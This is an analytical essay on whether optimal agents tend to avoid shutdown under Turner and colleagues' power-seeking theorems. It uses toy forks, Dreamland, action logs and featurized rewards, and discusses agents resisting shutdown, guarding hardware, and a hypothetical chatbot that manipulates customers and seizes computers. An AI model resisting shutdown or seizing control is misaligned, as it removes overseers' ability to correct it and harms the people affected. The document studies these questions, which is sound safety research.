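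The powering-down state added to the fork earlier removes this advantage. Each goal under which a bad waypoint deters the agent from continuing is then matched by one under which a bad powering-down state deters it from shutting down, so the guarantee for continuing holds again at every γ. A theorem that covers all discount rates must cover agents that care about each step along the way, so the two branches have to match step by step, which makes the required symmetries hard to satisfy. For an agent that maximises average reward, only the final states need to match.

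The reversal can also occur when rewards are drawn at random. Turner proves that, even when rewards are IID, their distribution can determine which action is most likely to be optimal. If bad outcomes in the fork usually differ from one another far more than good ones do, the worst state an agent passes through largely determines its total. The probability that continuing is best can then fall to nearly 5/12 at γ = 0.5, the same share as 10 placements in 24.

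As γ rises toward 1, the optimal policy for each reward function changes only finitely many times and then settles, but there is no discount rate below 1 at which it has settled for every reward function. For example, an agent that assigns 0.995 to shutdown, 0 to the waypoint and 1 to the better of A and B shuts down at γ = 0.99, while a more patient agent with the same rewards would continue. For a continuous distribution over reward functions, the probability that an option is optimal varies smoothly enough that a strict majority in the limit also holds over some range of discount rates below 1. The width of that range depends on the distribution.

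### Moves that can be undone

POWER also depends on the discount rate. Turner and colleagues compare a state where the agent can immediately choose between two end states with one where it must wait one step and can then choose among three. Under uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate, and the second has POWER 1/2 + γ/4. The second state therefore has more POWER only when γ exceeds 2/3.

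Waiting out that step raises the agent's POWER from 1/2 + γ/4 to 3/4, a gain of (1 − γ)/4. This gain, like every such gain, disappears as γ approaches 1. In the limit, a state's POWER already includes whatever the agent could reach from it later, so no action can be expected to increase it. For example, someone who was certain they could earn a fortune, and didn't mind how long it took, would already have the fortune's POWER by this measure. For very patient agents, "seeking POWER" can therefore only mean choosing an action that gives up less of it than the alternative.

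A step that the agent can reverse has little effect on its POWER when γ is close to 1. By Proposition 5.5, if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). The agent can always step to the other state first and then act optimally from there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward by starting in the worse state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

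The same reasoning applies to any region where the agent can reach every state from every other with certainty. In the limit, all states in the region have equal POWER, because the same long-run patterns are available from each. A patient robot's POWER stays the same as it moves between connected rooms, until it goes through a door it cannot go back through. The theorems about patient agents are therefore most useful for analysing irreversible choices, and of little use for the many ordinary moves between them.

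Which branch is irreversible also matters. If the agent in the fork example could step back from the waypoint to the start, continuing would no longer commit it to anything, while shutting down would still remove all its other options.

However, the action that preserves the most POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. Suppose an agent can stay where it is forever or move directly to any of four end states. Under uniform rewards, its current state has POWER 5/6 and each end state has POWER 1/2. Staying preserves the most POWER, but at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it is optimal for only one fifth of goals. For the other four fifths, it is optimal to move to an end state immediately.

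This counts against the idea that most optimal agents keep as much POWER as they can, but it doesn't contradict Theorem 6.13. There are four lasting states elsewhere and one here, so the theorem correctly predicts that going elsewhere is optimal for most goals. Turner compares such an agent to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

### A shutdown the agent can leave

If a standby state replaces shutdown in the fork example, the agent can stay on standby forever, or it can wake itself and go to the waypoint, where it still chooses between A and B.

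Letting the agent leave standby does not change the best first move for any goal at any discount rate below 1. If standby is worth more per step than continuing, the agent enters it and stays. If standby is worth less, entering it only delays the benefit of continuing. Under uniform rewards, continuing is therefore still best with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

The POWER ranking, however, reverses. An agent on standby has the same two next moves as an agent at the start, so both states have the same POWER, which in the limit is 3/4, compared with 2/3 at the waypoint. Going on standby therefore leads to more POWER than continuing, but it is the best first move for only a third of goals.

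These numbers match the earlier example from Turner and colleagues' Appendix B, and the altered fork shows how they can arise. Standby has more POWER than the waypoint because it offers the waypoint's two options plus the option of remaining on standby. For the third of goals that value standby most, the agent uses that extra option. For the rest, going to standby first takes an extra step and has no benefit.

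The result holds only if the agent discounts future reward at least slightly. If the agent cared only about its average reward, the detour would make no difference, and going on standby first would be among its best moves whatever its goal. Continuing would be among its best moves for only two thirds of goals, because it permanently rules out standby. The probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 come from the limit as γ approaches 1 from below, where the agent always prefers the shorter of two routes to the same place.

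Corollary 6.14 still applies to the altered fork, and it correctly implies that most goals do not favour staying on standby forever. But it no longer follows that most goals favour avoiding standby altogether, because an agent can enter standby and still end up elsewhere, which is impossible with an end state.

The change also affects how much an agent would give up to avoid being switched off, which a count of best actions doesn't measure. An agent with γ = 0.99 that assigns 10 to A and 0 to everything else earns 9.9 per step by continuing. It would lose all of that if shut down permanently, but only about 0.1 if put on standby for a single step, and a more patient agent would lose even less from standby. Two thirds of goals may favour continuing in both versions of the fork, but in the standby version a very small penalty for resisting is enough to make a patient agent accept the interruption.

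That conclusion assumes that the agent can wake itself. If only its operators can wake it, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they never will, the agent loses at least a tenth as much by going on standby as it would by being shut down permanently, however patient it is.

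## Splitting shutdown into many states

Suppose the fork in the running example describes a warehouse robot that can power down with its arm raised, level or lowered. The operators care only whether the robot is off, so a modeller working for them would draw one shutdown state. A modeller who also records the arm's position would draw three. Both models describe the same robot with the same abilities in the same warehouse, but splitting shutdown into three states changes what most goals favour from continuing to shutting down.

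Suppose the agent can choose freely among m shutdown end states. Two of the 2 + m end states are reached through the waypoint, so for an agent that maximises average reward with IID rewards, continuing is best with probability 2/(2 + m).

| Shutdown end states (m) | Probability that continuing is best | What most goals favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2/3 | Continuing |
| 2 | 1/2 | Neither (an exact tie) |
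| 3 | 2/5 | Shutting down |
| 8 | 1/5 | Shutting down |
| 98 | 1/50 | Shutting down |

This reversal follows from the theorems of Turner and colleagues rather than contradicting them. By Theorem 6.13, goals tend to favour whichever set of long-run patterns contains a copy of the other. With one shutdown state, A and B contain a copy of it. With two, each side is a copy of the other, so they tie in every orbit. With three, the shutdown states contain a copy of A and B, with one state left over. With four, Turner and Tadepalli's multiplier guarantees at least twice as many goals for shutting down as for continuing. Corollary 6.14 holds throughout, but it implies only that most goals favour ending somewhere other than, say, shutdown with the arm raised, and shutdown with the arm lowered counts as somewhere else.

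When the second shutdown state appears, one goal in six switches from continuing to shutting down. These goals give the new state the highest reward and A or B the second highest. They exist only because a goal's reward in the model can depend on the arm's position. If every goal gave all the arm positions the same reward, no goal would switch, and continuing would be best with probability 2/3 at any m.

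### Which divisions change the count

Dividing every end state equally doesn't change the probability. If the modeller records ten arm positions for shutdown, ten for A and ten for B, then 20 of the 30 end states lie behind the waypoint and the probability is still 2/3. It changes only when the model is finer on one side than on the other, which can result from merging states as well as splitting them. If the modeller merges A and B into a single "still running" state, the fork has one end state on each side, so neither side has a majority.

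It also matters whether the agent can choose its shutdown state. Suppose the arm drops into one of its m positions at random when the power goes off. Shutting down then earns the average of the m rewards instead of the largest. If the rewards are uniform draws between 0 and 1, continuing is best with probability 3/4 − 1/(12m), which rises from 2/3 towards 3/4 as m grows. So for these rewards, splitting shutdown into states that the agent can't choose between makes continuing slightly more likely to be best.

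If the robot does choose among the shutdown states, and does so at the start, it has m separate shutdown actions. Each is best with probability 1/(2 + m), half the probability for continuing, even when m is 98. Shutdown has a majority in that case only if the 98 actions are counted as one. The POWER ordering doesn't reverse here either, since each shutdown state has POWER 1/2 under uniform rewards and the waypoint still has 2/3. But if the robot first enters a powering-down state and sets its arm there, that state has POWER m/(m + 1), which exceeds 2/3 when m is at least three.

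### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad bases an objection on this kind of reversal. He starts with an environment where the agent can enter a room on the left, enter one on the right or shut down permanently. He then replaces the shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

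If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering a room. This holds at every discount rate because Dreamland can match the rooms step by step. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay put in each of them. One corresponds to the room's entrance, and the other two to the states beyond it. In the running fork, a Dreamland of n such states affects a patient agent in the same way as n separate shutdown states, so continuing is best with probability 2/(2 + n).

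Dreamland states also have high POWER. Under uniform rewards, each state in an n-state Dreamland has POWER n/(n + 1), because the agent can go to the best of the n states and stay there. With nine states, POWER is 0.9, compared with 2/3 at the waypoint. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that withdraws from the world forever into Dreamland is therefore seeking more power than one that keeps working. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already observed that an agent could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best.

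A defender of the theorems could give two answers about what to expect an agent to do when it learns of Dreamland, and Thorstad sees problems with both.

The defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. But then the danger is easy to remove, because designers need only teach their agents about Dreamland. An argument that artificial agents threaten human existence needs a threat that people can't easily fix, which Thorstad calls a durable threat.

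The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and so would value the whole of Dreamland about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply. But if a designer can replace one state with a vast network without much effect on behaviour, then the fact that shutdown is a single state was already poor evidence about behaviour.

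In the 2024 paper, Thorstad presents the same dilemma, with the answers in reverse order, as a problem of "designer neutrality", meaning that the theorems assume very little about the people who build the agent. Thorstad adds that the reply about sophisticated agents leads into a discussion of how agents evaluate states, where most of Turner and colleagues' results no longer apply.

Even if most agents would enter Dreamland, a designer's particular agent might not. An agent that assigns 10 to A and 1 to every dream will continue rather than enter Dreamland, whether Dreamland has three states or a million. Teaching agents about Dreamland works only on those whose favourite outcome is in it, so designers who relied on this method would need a reason to treat their agent's goal as a random member of an orbit.

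However, anyone who infers from the count that a real agent will probably avoid shutdown needs the same grounds. Turner and colleagues do make an inference of this kind. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking when their conditions hold. Anyone who expects this when shutdown is one state must expect the opposite when Dreamland replaces it. Thorstad's point is therefore stronger as a test of consistency than as a safety proposal. The proposal is also weak because a real Dreamland would run on hardware that somebody outside could unplug, which would give an agent that liked it there a reason to guard the hardware. The model excludes this only by stipulating that nothing can end the dream.

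Suppose also that a share p of goals assign every Dreamland state its own independent reward, while the rest treat Dreamland as one outcome. In the fork, continuing is then best with probability at least (1 − p) × 2/3, however large Dreamland is. So if p is at most 1/4, continuing is still best for most goals.

### The reply that the encoding fixes the model

Turner had answered an earlier form of this worry. Critics had told him that an end state in one of his examples might be a million states that look alike to people. Most goals would then favour going there, so the theorems seemed to depend on the modeller's subjective choice. Turner initially agreed but later changed his mind.

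His reply starts with how a trained agent receives observations and issues actions. Its designers chose the formats for both. These formats determine what counts as a state or an action, and the task's dynamics determine which states lead to which. As long as the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the designers have specified an MDP, and a critic can't substitute a different one.

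Turner considers the objection that Pac-Man's game-over screen is actually five googolplex (5 × 10^(10^100)) different states. He replies that this is a factual claim about how the game is encoded, and that it is false. But he accepts that if reward functions could distinguish that many versions of the screen, and the player could choose among them, most goals would make it optimal to let the ghost win at once.

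The reply works for Pac-Man. A screen with a million pixels and 16.8 million possible colours for each can show about 10^7,200,000 different images, far fewer than a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). The game also shows just one particular screen when the ghost on the left catches the player. If the programmers had let a caught player type three initials onto that screen, going left would lead to 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 end states, and the model would have to include them all.

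The published example already divides death into several states. In Turner and colleagues' version of the game, the game-over state "shows the final configuration", so a player who dies after eating more dots ends on a different screen. Only a player who survives the first ghost can reach those later deaths, so they add to the long-run patterns available by surviving. The screens are separate states even though the player is dead in all of them, because a reward function defined over screens can assign them different rewards.

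Under this reply, the designer chooses the model instead of the theorist. Suppose two teams train the same warehouse robot. One gives it a single on/off flag as its observation of shutdown, and the other gives it a picture that includes the arm. The probability that continuing is best is 2/3 for the first team's robot and 2/5 for the second's. Turner thinks a forecaster should list the encodings that designers might use, decide which goals are likely under each, and then apply the theorems. He doesn't claim that there is one correct encoding. He thought it plausible, but did not assert, that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the result in practice, although in the fork it determines which side has the majority.

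### When nobody knows which distinctions the agent draws

Turner's reply assumes that goals assign rewards to the states that the encoding defines, as reward functions do in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. But a trained network may sort its inputs into categories that nobody specified. It might treat two pictures that differ in a thousand pixels as the same situation, or react strongly to a detail its designers never noticed. If such a system has goals, they probably concern its own categories. Turner has since come to think that the theorems are relevant to utility functions inside an agent, defined over the agent's own way of dividing up the world, and not to optimal policies for a reward function.

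On that reading, the input format no longer determines m. It limits how many differences the agent can perceive at one moment, but that limit is far too high to help, because pictures of a switched-off robot can vary in millions of pixels. The agent could care about one of those differences or a million. A more basic question is whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses human override as a cost to an agent, calls this an open empirical question.

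An experimenter could try to measure m by offering an agent two forms of shutdown and checking whether it would give up anything to get one instead of the other. If it never would, the two forms should count as one. But an experimenter who can run this test can presumably also find out how the agent ranks shutdown against A, and would then not need m.

The reply also doesn't help a defender with Dreamland. Designers could build Dreamland's states and give the agent inputs that tell them apart, so nobody would be misdescribing the encoding. Turner's position on the five googolplex screens commits him to saying that optimal policies for most goals would enter Dreamland. If he added that actual agents wouldn't enter because they would have no reason to prefer one dream to another, he would be relying on knowledge of their goals. The encoding determines which differences a goal could depend on,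 but to forecast what an agent will do, we also need to know which of those differences its goal does depend on.

### Requiring goals to treat the parts alike

The same difficulty arises outside MDPs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses decision trees and represents ignorance about an agent's goals by assuming that any assignment of utilities to a list of outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. If the list is "shutdown, A, B", this assumption implies that shutdown is best with probability 1/3, but if shutdown is split into three shutdown states that differ in the robot's arm position, the probability that one of them is best is 3/5. Ignorance about the robot's goals can't justify both figures. This is a standard problem in the philosophy of probability for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing is known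 to favour one of them.

The probability that continuing is best stays at 2/3 if, under every goal, all the shutdown states have the same reward. It stays close to 2/3 if the rewards are nearly the same. For example, suppose each goal has a single uniformly drawn reward for being off, plus a bonus of at most 0.05 that depends on the arm's position. Continuing is then best with probability at least 0.616, however many positions there are.

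The orbits in the theorems don't meet this requirement, because even when the original goal is indifferent to the position of the arm, most goals in its orbit are not. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to A, 5 to B and 1 to each of three shutdown states. Of the 20 distinct ways to assign these five values, 12 favour shutting down because they give the 10 to a shutdown state. Only two treat the three shutdown states alike, and both favour continuing. A count that preserves the indifference has to shuffle rewards among groups of states, which amounts to merging the three shutdown states again.

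The grouping has to apply to shutdown as well as to continuing. If goals distinguish c kinds of outcome behind the waypoint and s kinds of shutdown, and assign each kind an independent reward, continuing is best with probability c/(c + s). Splitting shutdown into more states therefore lowers this probability only if goals distinguish the new states. Once s exceeds c, shutdown is best for most goals.

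It is plausible that c will usually be much larger for goals about the agent's own activities, since an agent that is switched off has nothing left to do and a running agent can do many things. This is less plausible for goals about the world, which carries on after the agent has stopped. For example, a robot whose goal is to have its parcels in a certain order can arrange them and then power down. For such a goal, each arrangement it could leave behind is a separate shutdown state.

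## Adding a record of past actions

Recording everything a robot has done splits nearly every state in the model, whereas recording the position of its arm splits only one. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an example from the commenter Ofer, in which a student describes every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Two routes to the same place now end in different states because they leave different blog entries. Since routes never rejoin, the map of the environment becomes "a tree with a constant branching factor".

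Ofer uses "unrolling" to mean adding a log of past actions that affects nothing else in the environment, and argues that this can be done to any environment. If rewards are independent across the enlarged set of states, every state has the same POWER, so no action gains more POWER than another.

### The fork with a log

Suppose the agent in the running fork example has two buttons and presses one at each step. At the start, the left button shuts it down and the right button makes it continue. At the waypoint, the left button leads to A and the right button leads to B. After shutdown the buttons do nothing, but the agent keeps pressing them in the model because an MDP requires an action in every state, even an end state.

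Without a log, both presses lead back to the same shutdown state. With a log that holds two presses, they lead to different end states, "shut down, then left" and "shut down, then right". Including A and B, there are now four end states, two on each side, so the share for continuing falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it does with two arm positions.

With the log, the tie holds at every discount rate because the two branches match step by step. Swapping shutdown with the waypoint, and the two logged shutdown states with A and B, turns each branch into the other, so Proposition 6.9 applies in both directions. Under uniform rewards, shutdown and the waypoint also have the same POWER, 2/3, because each offers a choice between two end states.

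A longer log gives the same result. If it holds n presses, shutdown splits into 2ⁿ⁻¹ end states, while A and B split into 2ⁿ⁻² each because the agent reaches them one press later. Shutdown therefore has as many end states as A and B combined, which cancels the waypoint's advantage of leading to two end states.

POWER is equal in every state only if the log never fills up, in which case each state is the root of an identical infinite tree. Turner objected that such a log requires infinitely many states, while his theorems cover finite environments. With the two-press log, POWER in the limit of no discounting is 4/5 at the start, 2/3 after one press and 1/2 at the end. But the agent only chooses between states that are the same number of presses from the start, so the finite log still removes the incentive.

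The count over logged states also depends on how many buttons do the same thing. Turner and colleagues treat two actions as equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so a second shutdown button makes no difference in the original fork, but it does in the logged one. If the agent has three buttons at every step, and two of them shut it down at the start, continuing is best for only a third of goals, because each first press is best for an equal share, whatever it does in the world.

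### Old goals and new goals

Turner agreed with Ofer that most goals over the logged states don't favour avoiding shutdown, but disagreed about what this implies, because the logged environment allows many goals that the original didn't.

If we keep the original goals, one that assigned 10 to shutdown now assigns 10 to both logged versions of shutdown, and the agent behaves as it did before. It still continues under four of the six goals in the original table, so the share remains 2/3. The share falls to 1/2 only if we draw new goals that can give each logged state its own reward.

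The six old goals fall into three orbits of the enlarged environment:

| Values on the four end states | Arrangements | Favour continuing | Favour shutdown | Tied | Arrangements that ignore the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0, 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2, both for continuing |
| 10, 5, 5, 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2, both for continuing |
| 10, 10, 5, 0 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2, both for shutdown |

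Each orbit as a whole is evenly balanced, but the goals that ignore the log favour continuing by four to two. Turner made the same point about probability distributions. A distribution that was uniform over the original goals is highly structured after unrolling, because it puts all its weight on goals that reward states equally if they differ only in their logs.

Ofer doubted that a device with no influence on anything could make the instrumental convergence thesis inapplicable. Turner replied that he still expected convergence in practice, because the goals people want to give an agent are structured. He denied only that convergence holds for most unstructured goals over the logged states.

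Ofer preferred to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with simpler goals counting for more. Ofer and Turner then disagreed about whether this would favour goals that ignore the log. Turner pointed out that a goal can depend on the log and still be simple, for instance "1 if the log begins with this sequence, 0 otherwise". Ofer answered that few goals that depend on the log are simple.

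Both claims are right. With two buttons, a sequence of 20 presses takes 20 bits to write down, but a goal that passes or fails every such sequence independently takes 2²⁰ bits, or about a million. Neither fact tells us what share of likely goals depend on the log. Call that share q, and suppose that these goals have no bias towards either button. Half of them then favour continuing, and so do two thirds of the rest, which gives

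P(continuing is best) = q/2 + 2(1 − q)/3 = 2/3 − q/6

If half of all goals depend on the log, continuing is best with probability 7/12. This probability stays above 1/2 for any q below 1. Unless several buttons lead to shutdown, the log is therefore much less of a threat to the incentive than Dreamland, where new states could give shutdown a large majority.

### Whether the world already contains a log

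Ofer thought that ordinary environments could already contain an action log. If a room has a security camera, the recording shows what the robot did, so a model that includes the recording also includes a log. Turner replied that a robot can't affect the recording after it is destroyed. Ofer's log would have to keep registering the agent's choices even then.

Ofer then proposed a different kind of shutdown, in which the robot is sealed in a box and can't influence anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, the robot is effectively shut down, but its choices still leave traces inside the box.

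These two kinds of shutdown give different counts, even when we draw goals afresh over the logged states. If shutdown ends the agent's choices, a log of n presses can end in only one way when the agent shuts down at the first press, but in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways when it continues. The share for continuing is 2/3 with two presses, as in the original fork, and 1,024/1,025 with eleven. A log that stops at shutdown therefore strengthens the incentive to continue, which disappears only if the log keeps going after shutdown.

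Turner's description fits an ordinary power switch better, because a computer without power doesn't choose anything. Ofer's box fits an agent that keeps running after losing access to the outside world. For such an agent, the tie is a real feature of the environment, provided its goals can depend on what happens in the box.

Turner also argued that a log differs from other objects because it divides the state neatly into a history of actions and everything else. Ofer replied that this division is unnecessary if one could work out the agent's whole history of actions from the present state of the world, because different histories then never lead to the same state. Physical traces such as footprints or warmed air can therefore serve as well as a written record. Any deterministic world whose past can be reconstructed from its present meets this condition, except where two actions have exactly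 the same effect.

In a later discussion of goals over histories, Turner accepted that reversible dynamics amount to keeping a log if the agent observes the full state. If the agent observes only part of the state, reversibility isn't enough to remove the incentive, because the traces of past actions may be in the part it doesn't observe.

The exception for actions with the same effect matters here because it covers an agent that has shut down, whose actions no longer make any difference. A reversible world can preserve a record of everything an agent does while running and still allow only one future after shutdown. Reversibility then has the same effect as the log that stops at shutdown, and makes continuing to run best for almost all goals over the final state.

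Ofer also described a sales chatbot in a world whose state specifies the position of every atom. At each step, the text the bot chooses appears in the world, and nothing can prevent this. Ofer thought an optimal bot might still manipulate the customer, seize computers and block interference to increase the customer's payments.

Turner replied that this world has the same graph as one in which the agent writes a string in slot t at step t. Renaming states doesn't change how many goals in an orbit favour an outcome. If most goals favoured a takeover in the first world, most would also have to favour the corresponding strings in the second, where no string has any advantage. But Ofer had one particular goal in mind, the customer's payments. That goal may well favour a takeover even though most goals over the same states don't, so the two positions are compatible.

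### Histories, observations and states

Turner then compared three sets of goals for the same environment. He found no convergence when goals can depend on the full history of actions and observations, strong convergence when they can depend only on the history of observations, and moderate convergence when they can depend only on individual states.

A small extension of the fork shows why the middle case is the strongest. The agent now makes three button presses, each left or right, and observes only the colour of a lamp. Pressing left first shuts the agent down, and the lamp stays dark whatever it presses afterwards. Pressing right first keeps it running, and each of the two later presses turns the lamp red (left) or green (right).

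| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after continuing | Share for continuing | Share with ten later presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses and colours | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The final colour | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If a goal can't depend on the presses, the four outcomes after shutdown merge into one, because the lamp is dark in all of them. The four outcomes after continuing remain distinct, because the colours show which buttons the agent pressed. If the goal can't depend on the order of the colours either, outcomes after continuing also merge, so "red, then green" and "green, then green" both become "green". The last row is the original fork, with a dark lamp for shutdown, red for A and green for B.

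Making goals coarser can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive, depending on which branch loses more distinctions. Turner explains the change using the swaps in the proof. The swap that balances the two branches exchanges a history in which the agent shuts down with one in which it continues. Applying this swap to a goal that ignores actions often produces a goal that depends on them, and that goal is outside the set being counted.

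Turner's example uses an n × n image of black and white pixels. The agent flips one pixel per step for 50 steps, but if it flips the first pixel on its first move, its later actions have no effect. With a 100 × 100 image, that move leads to a single observation history, while flipping the second pixel instead leaves 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, histories available. In every orbit, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as flipping the first for all but at most one in about 10¹⁹⁶ goals over observation histories.

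The ratio can be enormous even if the agent survives. If the first move restricts the agent to two pixels for the rest of the episode, it still has 2⁴⁹ histories to choose from, about 560 trillion, but the unrestricted agent has more than 10¹⁸¹ times as many.

For goals over states, Turner shrinks the image to 2 × 2 and lets the final image, together with whether the agent is alive, determine its average reward. He counts 16 final images for a surviving agent and one for a dead agent, so survival is as good as death or better for at least 16/17 of each orbit. The count for a surviving agent should be eight, because every step flips one pixel and only half of the images can appear after 50 flips. That lowers the share to 8/9. Both figures are far below the share for observation histories, of which there are 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, even for this tiny image. Turner suggests that an optimal agent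 with a random goal over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function over states.

All these examples are deterministic. In at least one simple case, randomness creates an interesting incentive for goals over actions and observations, which Turner had doubted, though he said that it depends on the details. Suppose that in the two-press fork with a log, the lamp turns red or green at random after the agent continues, whichever button it presses. The agent can choose either of the two shutdown histories with certainty. The four histories after continuing form two pairs, and the agent can choose the pair but not the history within it. If each history's value is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, shutting down is best with probability 71/120, or about 59 per cent, because averaging two values makes a very high result less likely. But if one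 history is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, continuing is best in four of the six arrangements.

### Shah's argument about coherence

The result for full histories is closely related to an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, one such function assigns 1 to each action the policy would choose after a given history and 0 to every other action, so the policy earns the highest possible score at every step. Shah was objecting to writers who had reasoned that a very capable agent will have coherent preferences, that an agent with coherent preferences maximises expected utility, and that such an agent will pursue goals in the dangerous way Omohundro described.

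This works for a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and a policy filled in at random. None of them seems to be pursuing a goal, but all of them maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes in its discussion of Shah that others had made this observation before.

The scoring method matters if shutdown stops the agent from earning more points. A robot that earns one point per twitch has a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to acquire spare parts. A robot whose entire history scores 1 if every action in it matches the policy, and 0 otherwise, has no such reason, because a history in which it follows the policy until it breaks down also scores 1. Shah's argument requires the second kind of utility function, in which the agent can't make up for departing from the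 policy by earning more points later.

Shah shows that every behaviour is optimal for some utility function, and Turner shows by counting that every behaviour is optimal for equally many. The lamp example has eight possible sequences of presses. If goals can assign each sequence its own value, each sequence is best for one eighth of goals. An agent with a random goal of this kind would therefore appear to press buttons at random, and it would begin with shutdown half the time.

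Goals over states are much less flexible. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function over the states of Pac-Man for which an optimal player with a discount rate near 1 begins by circling the level anticlockwise. He said that such functions exist but are harder to write than ones that simply reward a list of moves. In the lamp example, no goal over the final colour can strictly favour reaching green via red over reaching it via green.

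Turner also extended the count from utility functions to preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they correspond to a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Shuffling the outcomes in the preferences shuffles the utilities in the same way, so the proportion that favour continuing is the same in the orbit of a preference ordering as in the orbit of its utility function.

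So whether coherence helps predict an agent's behaviour depends on what the agent's preferences are over. Suppose an observer knows only that an agent has coherent preferences over the three end states of the fork, and considers every shuffle equally likely. The observer should then expect the agent to continue with probability 2/3. If the preferences are over full histories of actions and observations, knowing that they are coherent doesn't help the observer predict the agent's first move.

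This supports Shah's claim that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that real systems will behave like the twitching robot. Shah agreed that nobody would build an intelligent system that ignored its own knowledge in that way, and he thought it likely that people would build agents with goals. But he argued that this is a prediction about the people who build them, which a theorem about coherent preferences can't establish.

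### Separating the log from the goals

Ofer's construction changes the environment and the set of goals at the same time, but it is possible to make either change alone.

Adding the log preserves the incentive in all three senses if we keep the old goals. Each goal has the same best action as before, continuing is still best for the same majority of goals, and the ranking of states by POWER averaged over those goals doesn't change.

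Even without the log, the share of goals that favor continuing falls to 1/2 if we let goals depend on the agent's history of button presses, including those after shutdown. The fork is unchanged and still has a single shutdown state. The log only lets us write these goals as rewards for states, the form that the 2019 theorems require.

Adding the log therefore does not by itself change the incentive, which disappears because the set of goals also changes. If a company fits its warehouse robots with recorders that nobody reads, a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has no more reason to accept shutdown than it had before. The same reasoning does not apply if the operators read the recordings, because the robot's actions then affect what the operators do next.

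## Changing which goals are counted

The set of goals can also change while the environment stays the same. In their theorems, Turner and colleagues count every way of assigning a goal's rewards to the states, and most of these assignments are goals that nobody would write down. For example, Pac-Man's designers give points for eating dots, but a typical reshuffling of those rewards gives a high reward to one screen and a low reward to an almost identical one, with no simple rule behind the difference. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody could specify a separate reward for each.

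Turner therefore asked what happens if a goal can depend only on certain features of a state. In the simplest case, such a featurized reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁ × f₁(s) + w₂ × f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, such as the number of dots eaten, and each weight sets how much its feature counts toward the goal. All goals use the same features and differ only in their weights, so the orbit of a goal now consists of every goal produced by permuting its weights among the features.

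### Three small grids

Turner works through three small grids in which the agent chooses a direction from a start square and maximises its average reward.

In the first grid, the agent can settle in two squares if it goes left and in three if it goes right. If every square can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee that going right is best for at least half of each orbit. The guarantee is no higher because the three squares contain only one full copy of the two, and the leftover square doesn't count. Turner conjectured a stronger theorem that would count part of a copy, but even that would guarantee only 3/5.

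Suppose the goal depends only on the shape drawn in the agent's square. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. A goal has one weight for each shape, and the triangle gets the highest weight in only a third of the arrangements. Going right is therefore among the best moves for at least 2/3 of every orbit. With these features, the grid has the same structure as the running fork, with the triangle in place of shutdown.

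In the second grid, the features are the agent's coordinates, so a goal has one weight for x and one for y. Going up leads only to the square (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and squares beyond it. Whenever going up is strictly best, swapping the two weights makes going right strictly best. The guarantee is therefore 1/2, as it was for the first grid without features.

The third grid also uses coordinates as features, but some of them are negative. The left path runs through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and the right path runs through (1, 0) to (1, 1). If each square had its own reward, every orbit would split evenly, because the two paths match square for square. Even this guarantee fails with coordinates as features. If the weights are −1 and −2, the agent earns 3 at the left end and −3 at the right end. Swapping the weights doesn't change these totals, so every goal in this orbit favours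 going left. When both weights are positive, all the goals in the orbit favour going right.

Counting within orbits can't determine which direction is best for most of these goals, because exchanging weights never changes their signs. If we also assume that every pair of weights is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed, the two directions are equally likely to be best.

### Matching features as well as states

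The original proof uses a swap of states that turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. For featurized goals, a swap of features has to do the same job. Turner gives a condition that ensures this: swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them. In symbols,

f(P(s)) = Q(f(s))

where f lists the features of a state, P swaps states and Q swaps features.

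The shape grid meets the condition. The triangle's square has features (1, 0, 0) and the star's has (0, 0, 1). Swapping the squares takes the triangle's square to the star's, and exchanging the first and third entries of the triangle's features gives the same result, (0, 0, 1). The third grid does not meet the condition, because the swap that matches the two paths takes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but exchanging the coordinates of (−1, −1) leaves them unchanged.

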